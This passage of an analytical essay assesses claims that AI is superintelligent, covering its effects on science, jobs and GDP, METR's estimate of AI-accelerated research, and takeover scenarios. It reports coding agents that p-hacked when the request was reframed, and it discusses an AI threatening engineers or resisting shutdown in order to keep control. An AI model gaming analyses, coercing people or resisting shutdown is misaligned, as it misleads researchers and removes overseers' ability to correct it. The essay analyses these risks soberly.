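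Human scientists then tested the system in a laboratory. During an infection, the repeats were copied into separate short pieces of RNA, so the virus apparently uses them for something, though nobody knows what. There was no evidence that the system edits genes, and Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that it may have no practical use. Biologists noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 but didn't turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012, so much work can remain after someone notices a pattern.

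Within days, researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre questioned whether the discovery was new. He told CNN that his work and Anthropic's were "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, and had stored drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses of these systems in a private account. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that other researchers say they have been studying the same structures since 2022.

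Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks it's more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. The Copenhagen work was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't compare the two sets of results.

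Anthropic says its scientists gave the agents "only high-level direction". Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more sceptical. He said that such systems do "grunt work" well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up two thirds of the six-person team behind Anthropic's paper. An expert can contribute a lot through a short instruction. Choosing to look at this family of enzymes, out of everything in the database, may have been the project's most valuable decision.

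If Mestre is right about the match, and the agents got no help from his work, the episode still supports Smith's claim about speed, since the agents would have found in a day what specialists had studied for years. The discovery would not be beyond human ability, though, and science might have gotten it only a few months before Mestre published.

### The work that doesn't get faster

Most research projects combine work that AI can speed up with work that it can't. Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take one year, the unchanged part still takes 1 − s years, and the other part now takes s/k years. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of:

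1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would only go twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | That share is 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
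| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

The table shows why a computer's speed, which is central to Smith's argument, adds so little by itself. When AI handles half of the work, going from 10 to 1,000 times as fast barely changes how long the whole job takes. AI would help much more if it could do more kinds of work.

A 1.8-fold speedup would be a great achievement for one project, but the same speedup across all research would offset less than 12 years of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured.

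Protein design shows how the limit arises in practice. Some drugs work by attaching tightly to a target in the body, and protein engineers used to take months to design a new protein that did this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude can now design them, and that some of its designs attach several times more tightly than the best published ones. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, a stage that still takes weeks. Suppose designing a protein used to take 12 weeks and testing it took four. If AI cuts the design stage to a day, the project takes just over four weeks instead of 16, and almost all of that time is spent on testing.

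AI can also analyse the results very quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a two-sentence prompt and a laboratory's raw data on a chemical sample. In about 20 minutes, Claude calculated that the sample was 96.4 per cent pure, almost exactly what the laboratory had found. Anthropic also observes that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in fields where people can check an answer fairly quickly.

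Drug development is harder to speed up. Suppose that a new drug takes four years of laboratory work followed by six years of trials in people. If AI made the laboratory work ten times as fast, the drug would arrive after 6.4 years instead of ten, which is about 1.6 times as fast. No improvement in the laboratory could get it below six years. A trial may have to follow patients for years to see whether they live longer, and a better AI can't shorten that wait.

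Checking AI's work takes time too. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* warns that biological databases are hard for agents to navigate, and that a small mistake, such as looking up a position in the wrong version of a genome, can invalidate everything that follows. If AI does half of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. If people then need an extra tenth of the original time to check the results, that falls to about 1.5.

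However, the formula measures how quickly one project finishes, and AI could help science in other ways. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose drugs better and raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs, though no trial would be shorter. AI can also speed up a larger share of the work, as in Ginkgo's laboratory, where AI planned the experiments and robots ran them. Even there, each mixture usually had to sit at 30°C for 20 hours while the protein formed, and the robots could only make up for the wait by incubating thousands at once.

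### More papers or more knowledge?

Smith acknowledged in March that scientists were publishing far more than before and that a lot of it seemed to be "low-quality slop". Two large studies support his claim about the increase in publishing.

Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), analysed about two million papers posted online before peer review. They identified probable LLM users from the style of their abstracts and compared their output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of LLM use. On arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, the probable users posted about a third more papers. On two sites for biology and social science, they posted over 50% more. The increase was largest for authors in Asia, many of whom have to write in a second language.

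Writing papers faster doesn't necessarily speed up research, and the study suggests that it has made good research harder to recognise. Sophisticated prose used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers probably written with an LLM, those with more complex language were less likely to be published in a journal.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. This may be partly because productive scientists are more likely to adopt new tools. The study also goes back to 1980, so much of the AI in it is older and more specialised than the systems Smith wrote about.

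They also found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than research that didn't, apparently because AI draws scientists to subjects that already have plenty of data. Smith expects AI to clear up questions that people neglect, but here it led scientists towards questions that were already popular, perhaps because they were still choosing the questions and wanted to publish work that others would cite. An agent told to work through a long list of obscure problems would behave differently, but someone would have to want the answers enough to pay for the work.

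Smith left open whether AI-generated papers would overwhelm peer review. Extra papers can also make good ones harder to find, even if some of the extra papers are good. Suppose a field used to produce 1,000 papers a month, 100 of them valuable, and now produces 2,000, 120 of them valuable. The field is learning more, but readers have to look through about 17 papers to find a valuable one, up from 10. If nobody has time for the extra reading, some of the new knowledge will go unused.

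Social science will probably face this problem sooner than most fields, because much of its work is analysing existing data. Smith quotes examples collected by the political scientist Alexander Kustov. The economist Paul Novosad reportedly produced a full research paper with AI in two to three hours, and the political theorist Yascha Mounk says that Claude can write a publishable theory paper in less than two. The economist Scott Cunningham estimates that a manuscript costs about $100 for editing, plus a Claude subscription. AI also makes new kinds of research possible, such as surveys that adapt to each person's answers, which a researcher can now set up in 15 minutes.

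The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott has gone furthest, with a project to produce 1,000 economics papers using AI and see what happens to a field when research costs almost nothing to produce. A thousand competent papers could teach economists a great deal if they answered important questions, but an AI-written paper can meet journals' standards without doing so. Journals developed those standards when a paper took months of work, which gave authors a reason to choose their questions carefully.

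Automating analysis also makes it easier to cheat. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses of meaningless data has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one such result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Publishing that one and hiding the rest is called p-hacking. It used to take a dishonest researcher days of tedious work, but an AI agent can run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon.

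The political scientist Andrew Hall and colleagues tested whether coding agents would p-hack, using data from published studies that had found little or no effect. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex normally gave sensible estimates, and refused when openly asked to p-hack. But when the researchers described the same task as a responsible way to report uncertainty, the agents searched for the largest effect they could find. They had more room to do this with observational data than with randomised experiments, which offer fewer defensible ways to analyse the results.

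The same tools can make research more reliable. An agent that can run hundreds of analyses can also report all of them, which would show whether a published result depends on one convenient choice of method. Agents could also repeat the calculations in thousands of old papers, a job that earns human researchers little credit. The effect on quality depends partly on whether journals require both kinds of check before publication.

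Smith expected it to become clear within a few months, and certainly within a few years, that AI had transformed science. Nine months later, it was clear that AI had transformed mathematics. In biology, AI had made one protein cheaper to produce and found a viral system with no known purpose, and in many fields it had greatly increased the number of papers. None of this shows that scientists as a whole were learning useful things faster. The most convincing evidence, such as new medicines, takes years to arrive. A drug AI discovered the day Smith published his essay would almost certainly still have been years from approval in December.

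## If superintelligence is here, why has daily life changed so little?

Slow clinical trials can explain why AI hasn't yet cured a disease, but not why most offices and shops look much as they did before. In his July essay on Noahpinion, Smith wrote that AGI or ASI was "certainly here", but that people still drove to work, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck. They were staying in their jobs longer, and productivity growth was decent but "nothing really amazing". AI had affected mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work, and there were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade earlier.

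### The economy in December 2026

Five months later, the American job market still showed no sign of machines replacing people in large numbers. Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November, partly because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

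Weak hiring has causes other than AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links it to high interest rates and inflation. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months, which is enough to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net immigration.

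Companies increasingly blame AI for layoffs. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 28 per cent of them to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Since 2023, companies have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI, or roughly one American job in 750 (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). AI-related cuts rose by 160 per cent in the first 11 months of the year, while cuts for all reasons fell by 41 per cent.

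These counts could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. It may also use AI instead of replacing people who leave, and layoff counts don't include those lost jobs.

Several studies have found that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, 中财网 reports, and companies are still at an early stage of adopting it. Layoffs have been relatively common at large companies that adopted AI, and the effects have been greater for early-career workers than for others.

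The data centre boom has raised US GDP, but by less than companies spend on it. VoxEU's *From AI investment to GDP growth* (2026) explains that a sizeable part of the money pays for imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported equipment, the project adds $30 million to American GDP.

This spending mostly measures what AI costs, since building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anything useful ever runs there. VoxEU expects the largest effects to come from higher productivity and changes in how companies organise their work. Early in 2026, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported that AI was improving fast but its effect on output was not. Even a clear rise in output per hour could be misleading. RAND divides such a rise into better-qualified workers, more equipment per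 worker, and a remainder that economists call total factor productivity. A data centre boom can increase equipment per worker, and so output per hour, before anyone has found a better way to work.

GDP also misses some of what AI does. Adair Turner, a former British financial regulator, argues in *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* that the more powerful a technology is, the faster it disappears from measured GDP. If AI drafts a contract for $1 that used to cost $500, the client is better off, but recorded spending falls by $499. Mathematics, the field AI has changed most, was never a large part of GDP. Smith estimates that American academic mathematicians earn at most $5 billion a year in total, which is less than 0.02 per cent of the US economy.

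### Four explanations

Perhaps there is no puzzle because Smith is using "superintelligence" too loosely. AI still falls short of the usual definition, and even the best models of November couldn't do an Epoch researcher's job unsupervised. A company that needs someone to check every piece of AI work can't get rid of that person. Brock (2026) goes further in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* and argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. If he is right, calling AI "smarter" than people gives us little basis for predicting how much richer it should make them.

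The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames bottlenecks in governance and other "frictions". Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, gives the example of clinical trials, whose cost has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. AI can suggest more drugs, but that doesn't make trials cheaper. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* argues that institutions won't adopt AI quickly, and points to university faculty senates as an example.

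The same essay describes a friction that gets worse as AI improves. Suppose half of all working hours go into work that AI can help people do ten times faster, such as writing software, and the other half into work it can't speed up, such as nursing. If people still want the two in the same proportions, total output rises by about 80 per cent. But nursing and similar work now takes up 91 per cent of working hours, so another tenfold speedup in writing software adds only about 9 per cent more output.

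Others, including Chollet and Sosin, argue that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. On this view, even if all the obstacles disappeared, a smarter machine would achieve little more than a clever person.

The last explanation is that adoption takes time. DeLong (2025), in *So Far We Would Only Expect Islands, Not Continents*, writes that technologies with many uses benefit companies only after they make other investments and redesign their work. A factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor saves some coal. It gains far more by giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building, but that means closing the old production line. One of Smith's readers made the same argument, writing that "it still takes time for concrete to cure" and that people had had good models for only about a year.

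These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations:

| Main cause | What should happen in the next few years |
|---|---|
| AI isn't superintelligent in the usual sense | Little changes until models can do whole jobs unsupervised, and then companies replace workers quickly |
| Frictions | The same models help much more in lightly regulated industries, and changing the rules raises output without better AI |
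| Diminishing returns to intelligence | Each new generation of models adds less than the last, even at companies that can use it freely |
| Adoption takes time | Companies that reorganise keep getting more productive, even if they never upgrade from today's models |

Progress in mathematics is evidence against diminishing returns, at least where answers are easy to check, because better models went from obscure Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis in eight months. The spread of AI into ordinary companies fits the explanation that change takes time. In November, insurers and makers of consumer products were among the firms citing AI for layoffs, and Procter & Gamble planned to use automation to cut its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

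The most likely explanation is that AI's abilities are still incomplete and adoption is slow. Models that can do a day's skilled work are very new, and they still make mistakes that someone has to catch. Slow adoption will probably matter more later, when AI produces more drugs than regulators can review and more designs than builders can build.

### What economists expect

Earlier inventions suggest that even superintelligence could take time to change daily life. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that average US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) puts productivity growth during the computer boom of the late 1990s and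 early 2000s at about 3 per cent a year, after which it faded.

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist behind that account of the past 150 years, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks people still do will hold back growth for a long time. If AI eventually automates nearly all of them, growth could exceed 5 per cent a year. Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic since the end of June, but he finished the paper before then.

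In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They still think annual growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent. Over ten years, annual growth of 4.5 per cent would make the economy about 55 per cent larger, while 15 per cent would make it four times as large.

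In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle complains that such forecasts are based almost entirely on what AI could produce and rarely account for what people want. She discusses Anthropic's scenarios, the most extreme of which combines 15.4 per cent growth with 12 per cent unemployment. Higher productivity makes people richer only if the extra output meets a need that someone can pay for.

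Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that most economic data show nothing unusual, but that people who work in AI can't reconcile its abilities with an economy that stays normal. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) reprints his lecture to an IMF meeting in October, in which he told the audience to expect significant, rapid change. People at AI companies see new models first, but that gives them no special knowledge of how quickly an insurer will reorganise its claims department.

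### Intelligence that companies can build

In his July essay, Smith says he thinks AI could make people much richer even if it never becomes far more capable than they are. He gives three reasons, each based on what computers already do well, so he is applying the combination argument to the economy.

Companies can manufacture more intelligence by building data centres, while nobody knows how to raise birth rates much. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. Robots, helped by better batteries, would extend that intelligence to physical work. Their intelligence doesn't have to fit inside them, because a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

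A reader objected that nobody builds physical capital without limit, because each extra machine adds less than the last. Smith agreed, and said that he expected only more machines per person. How much that helps depends on what the machines can do. Economists often approximate output per worker like this:

y = k^a

Here k is the amount of capital per worker compared with today, and a is the share of income that goes to capital owners, usually about a third. With eight times as much capital, output per worker doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). But if AI lets machines take over enough human tasks to raise a to two thirds, the same increase in capital quadruples it (8^(2/3) = 4).

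Smith's argument therefore depends on AI taking over many kinds of work, not just on a large number of data centres, so AI's remaining weaknesses matter again. Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* describes AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, during which growth rates stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

Companies also have to keep replacing the hardware. If chips last five years, a fifth of them need replacing each year to keep the number constant. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that large-scale automation would increase the share of output that goes into investment, and that the consumer market might become too small to pay for more AI research.

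Running more copies of an AI may also help less than Smith hopes. In November, Smith reported Ramez Naam's argument that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe. The data centre boom shows that companies are willing to build this kind of capital, but not yet that the returns will justify the cost.

### The know-how nobody wrote down

Smith's next reason is that some knowledge exists only in workers' habits. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does it, because each employee has different small tricks and may not be aware of all of them. He argues that China would otherwise have stolen the plans or paid former employees to reveal them.

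He gives the same explanation for China's power over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. They are hard to separate, and Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning to do it cheaply. Smith suggests American refiners could give their workers smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do, and put sensors throughout their plants. AI would study the recordings and propose small changes. Many would fail, but the refiners could keep the ones that worked and try again.

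This would help lagging companies catch up, which should increase competition and lower prices. Smith admits it could also discourage innovation, because a company gains less from an invention that rivals can quickly match.

His two examples involve different problems. Recording Zeiss's employees might capture what they know, but Zeiss has no reason to share the recordings. It also has a good reason not to make them, because its secrets are safe partly because there is no file to steal. The American refiners can record only their own workers, who don't know the Chinese tricks, so AI would have to help the refiners rediscover those tricks by experiment, which takes much longer than copying them.

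Smith imagines companies improving their processes five times faster than today. At that speed, matching four decades of Chinese experience would take eight years, and Chinese refiners could use the same method to stay ahead.

AI's attention to detail could still make a large difference. Suppose a new trick raises a plant's yield by 1 per cent, but the yield varies by about 5 per cent from batch to batch. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, the plant would need to make about 400 batches with the trick and 400 without, which would take more than two years at one batch a day. If an AI no better at chemistry than the plant's staff could use the sensor readings to cut the unexplained variation to 1 per cent, the plant would need only about 16 batches of each, which would take a month.

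The reader who objected to Smith's point about capital noted that capturing know-how is already a field of its own, and doubted that recordings would be enough, because they show what workers do but not why, and sometimes there is no clear reason. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) is more optimistic and argues that developers can automate any task by paying enough people to be recorded doing it and training on the results. That could work without anyone explaining the workers' reasons, as long as the recordings include what matters, but a camera may not capture details such as how hard someone presses.

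The closest evidence is the experiment in which GPT-5 helped make a protein more cheaply by improving a recipe through repeated small tests. But robots did the mixing and one number measured success, while a refinery has to balance purity, cost, waste and safety. Smith cites no factory that has used AI the way he describes, and he told a reader that "this whole post is speculative".

### Cloud laws

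Smith's most ambitious reason is that AI might find more "cloud laws", regularities he thinks are too complex for people but not for AI. His main example is language. In an earlier essay, "The Third Magic", he suggested that controlling complex things through such regularities, without reducing them to simple principles, might amount to a new scientific revolution.

A regularity can be too large for a person to learn without being mysterious. If a result depends on how 30 yes-or-no conditions combine, there are more than a billion possible combinations. That is too many for a textbook to list or a student to remember, but a computer could learn a good approximation of the pattern.

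Language is a weaker example than Smith thinks. He defines cloud laws as regularities too complex for a person "to either intuit or communicate". People can't fully state the rules of their language, but small children learn to follow them, so people can intuit them. LLMs have matched an ability people already had. AlphaFold is better evidence, because nobody can look at a protein's chemical sequence and sense what shape it will take.

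Both systems also had many examples to learn from. Smith hopes AI will find cloud laws in economics, sociology and political science, but the United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. If recessions depended on 30 conditions, a dozen examples would reveal almost nothing about how those conditions combine, however powerful the computer. His physical examples, such as plasma and turbulent air, are more promising because researchers can run new experiments and simulations.

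Using a law to control something also requires knowing what causes what. Central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often appear together. A model that learned only this pattern might predict that raising rates would increase inflation. Researchers need experiments or a good theory to avoid such mistakes, and governments rarely let anyone experiment on a whole economy.

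Patterns in human behaviour can also disappear once people use them. One of Smith's readers wrote that traders had used machine learning for decades to find relationships in financial markets that people would have missed. That is some support for cloud laws, but when enough traders buy shares on Thursday because a program predicts a rise on Friday, their buying raises the price early and the pattern disappears.

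The reader who raised control theory said AI had so far brought only marginal benefits in controlling machines such as fusion reactors. Smith replied by asking why simple feedback rules had never been able to produce natural language. This is a good reply about language, but turbulence, politics and other subjects each have to be considered separately, and for most of them nobody knows whether they resemble language in this respect.

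### Does the word "superintelligence" add anything?

Smith writes that the spread of intelligent machines would be "basically another industrial revolution", and that it has little to do with whether AI is smarter than people. His critics believe something similar. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, call AI a "normal" technology, but they say the same of electricity, so they think a normal technology can have enormous effects. They reject treating AI like a separate species. If Smith expects the effects of a very powerful ordinary technology, his economic argument would work as well without the word "superintelligence".

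Superintelligence usually means AI that can do virtually all mental work better than people. If such AI were also cheaper, employers would have little reason to keep paying office workers, and theahura thinks it almost true by definition that no jobs would be left. That may be too strong, since people might still want a human teacher or judge. But unemployment of 4.0 per cent is good evidence that companies didn't have such AI in December 2026. It isn't evidence against superintelligence in Smith's looser sense, which allows people to remain better at some parts of almost every job.

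Smith's version implies that AI's speed, memory and breadth will bring large gains even if its judgement stops improving. An economist who thinks output depends on better judgement would expect the gains to stop too. The prediction is useful, but a reader could accept it and still call the technology powerful AI rather than superintelligence.

The two sides also agree more than their language suggests. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but expects future jobs to be radically different and ends with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments show only that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect.

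In a footnote that Asia Times reprinted, Smith suggests that clever people overrate intelligence because it is what made them stand out. An economy needs many other things too, which helps to explain why growth has stayed ordinary. But economic growth is a poor measure of how much power a technology gives to whoever controls it. Few people would call nuclear weapons a normal technology, even though they have added almost nothing to GDP.

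## Could an AI like this take control from people?

Smith thinks the AI of March 2026 was already clever enough to take over the world, and that it lacked only the means. In the text that Asia Times republished, he bets that AI "could defeat humans and take control of Earth today" if it had:

- (A) permanent autonomy and long-term memory
- (B) highly capable robots
- (C) end-to-end automation of the AI production chain

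If people don't want to hand over control, he suggests, they should think about restricting one or more of these.

### What the bet assumes

Condition C is the largest assumption, and it includes most of what a sceptic would dispute. Making a modern AI takes mines, chip factories, power stations and data centres, as well as the research that produces the model. An AI that could run all of this without people could do much of the work in the economy. The models of March 2026 were far from able to do that. The physicist who agreed with Smith, for example, was using GPT-5.2 to write code and analyse results for a project that ran on a laptop.

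Perhaps Smith means that people would build the automated mines and factories and then put a March 2026 model in charge. The bet would then be that the model could use them well enough to defeat governments and armies, but he doesn't describe how. A long campaign takes thousands of steps, and the March models often failed at much shorter tasks. Their opponents would also have been looking for their mistakes.

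AI might be able to take control before it can survive without people. Governments rule over people they depend on for food and electricity. Similarly, an AI that still needed human engineers could pay or threaten them, as long as they couldn't switch it off first. Human extinction would become more plausible once AI could survive without people.

One of Smith's readers objected that the list leaves out a motive, because AI would also have to want control. An AI that met all three conditions and only did what its owners asked would make them extremely powerful but wouldn't be their rival. Smith could reply that AI doesn't need ambition to resist people. An agent told to run a company for decades might resist being switched off because it couldn't do the job otherwise. That would depend on how its developers trained it, which none of the three conditions covers. The owners might also order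 an AI to seize power for them, in which case it wouldn't need a motive of its own.

### Autonomy and memory

AI was quickly becoming more autonomous in 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software and research tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

In late February, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 14.5 hours. If the trend continued, the best models of early December would manage tasks of roughly 35 to 70 hours, and a task that takes a person a full working year (about 2,000 hours) would be one and a half to three and a half years away. This is only an extrapolation from a noisy figure, and a system that completes such tasks only half the time is poorly suited to permanent autonomy.

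Autonomy also depends on permission. Somebody has to pay for the computers an agent runs on and decide not to stop it. People can therefore limit an AI's autonomy even if it becomes able to work alone for years.

Memory has improved less. The two weaknesses Smith named in February, AI's lack of long-term memory and its inability to learn on the fly, remained in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still complained that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

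Developers can partly make up for this by letting a model keep notes. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the games in ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning. Notes work well for facts and rules, such as a client's dislike of slow openings, but less well for skills. Someone who has read excellent notes on editing still has to practise. An AI in control of the planet would face new problems for years, and would need to get better at solving them without waiting for its developers to train a new model.

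### Robots

In February Smith also expected heavy investment in robotics to give AI more and more control of the physical world. Robots already do well at narrow work in a controlled setting. In the protein experiment, Ginkgo's robots tested tens of thousands of mixtures that GPT-5 had designed, but people still had to handle the chemicals.

Even a small failure rate matters when nobody is there to help. Suppose a robot packs car parts correctly 95 per cent of the time. A factory can tolerate one failure in 20 attempts if a worker can pick up the dropped parts. If a second robot handled the failures equally reliably, only about one attempt in 400 would remain unfixed (0.05 × 0.05). But recovering from a failure is usually harder than the original task, because things can go wrong in so many ways.

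Smith's "highly capable" robots would also have to mend power lines, maintain chip-making machines and repair each other, probably while people tried to stop them, which is far harder than packing car parts.

### Automating AI research

The best evidence about condition C comes from METR, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

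METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's own version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

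Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit, and the company would have made about 1.2 units without it. METR was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, and thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation. METR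 also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Smith, who had also seen only the public version, wrote in his November essay that deciding how much of it to believe takes a lot of guesswork.

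Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic had been slightly more cautious, writing in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

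Crossing such a threshold is a warning about where research is going, and doesn't mean existing models are about to take over. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", thinks people read too much into such figures. In a note on a chart that Anthropic had published, he argues that AI can do every task it is given without running the whole process, and can run the whole process without speeding up progress. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep the work between tasks, which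 is essential but hard to specify. METR's evidence answers part of this, since METR measured how fast the models improved and not just how much work AI did. But the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero.

### Chips and electricity

Research is also only one part of producing AI. *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms and data used to build better AI, from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps make more of them. METR's assessment concerns software. An AI company could automate all its research and still depend on people to build its data centres, run chip factories and keep the electricity on.

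Smith's own example of know-how suggests that fully automating the chip supply will take a while. If nobody at Zeiss can fully explain how the company makes its mirrors, AI would have to learn from the people who make them or rediscover their methods, and it would need very good robots for either. In December 2026, full automation of the chip supply looked further away than anything else in Smith's three conditions.

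### Would automated research lead to an explosion?

An intelligence explosion might change that estimate, because an AI far beyond people might solve robotics and chip-making quickly. Whether one happens depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to get. Suppose that AI's ability takes a year to double for the first time:

| Each later doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
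|---|---|
| 20% less time than the one before | about 4.5 years |
| the same time | 10 years |
| 20% more time than the one before | about 26 years |

In the top row, the total never exceeds five years, no matter how many doublings there are. Ability would therefore become infinite after five years. That can't happen, but the calculation shows how fast a self-reinforcing process can run.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives one reason the loop might not run that fast. Someone has to train and test each new model before it can help with the next, and that takes time. Growth can't become infinite unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training always took at least three months, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however capable each one was. Ord adds that progress could still be faster than exponential.

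The writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much too weak even to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short parts of the research process, that each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. In a later post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he doubts that running many agents in parallel would overcome these limits.

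Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September. METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, is evidence against that, though the figure of 1.4 for all developers is lower than Anthropic's 1.9. His point about resources is harder to dismiss. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but according to Smith's summary they find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found in other fields.

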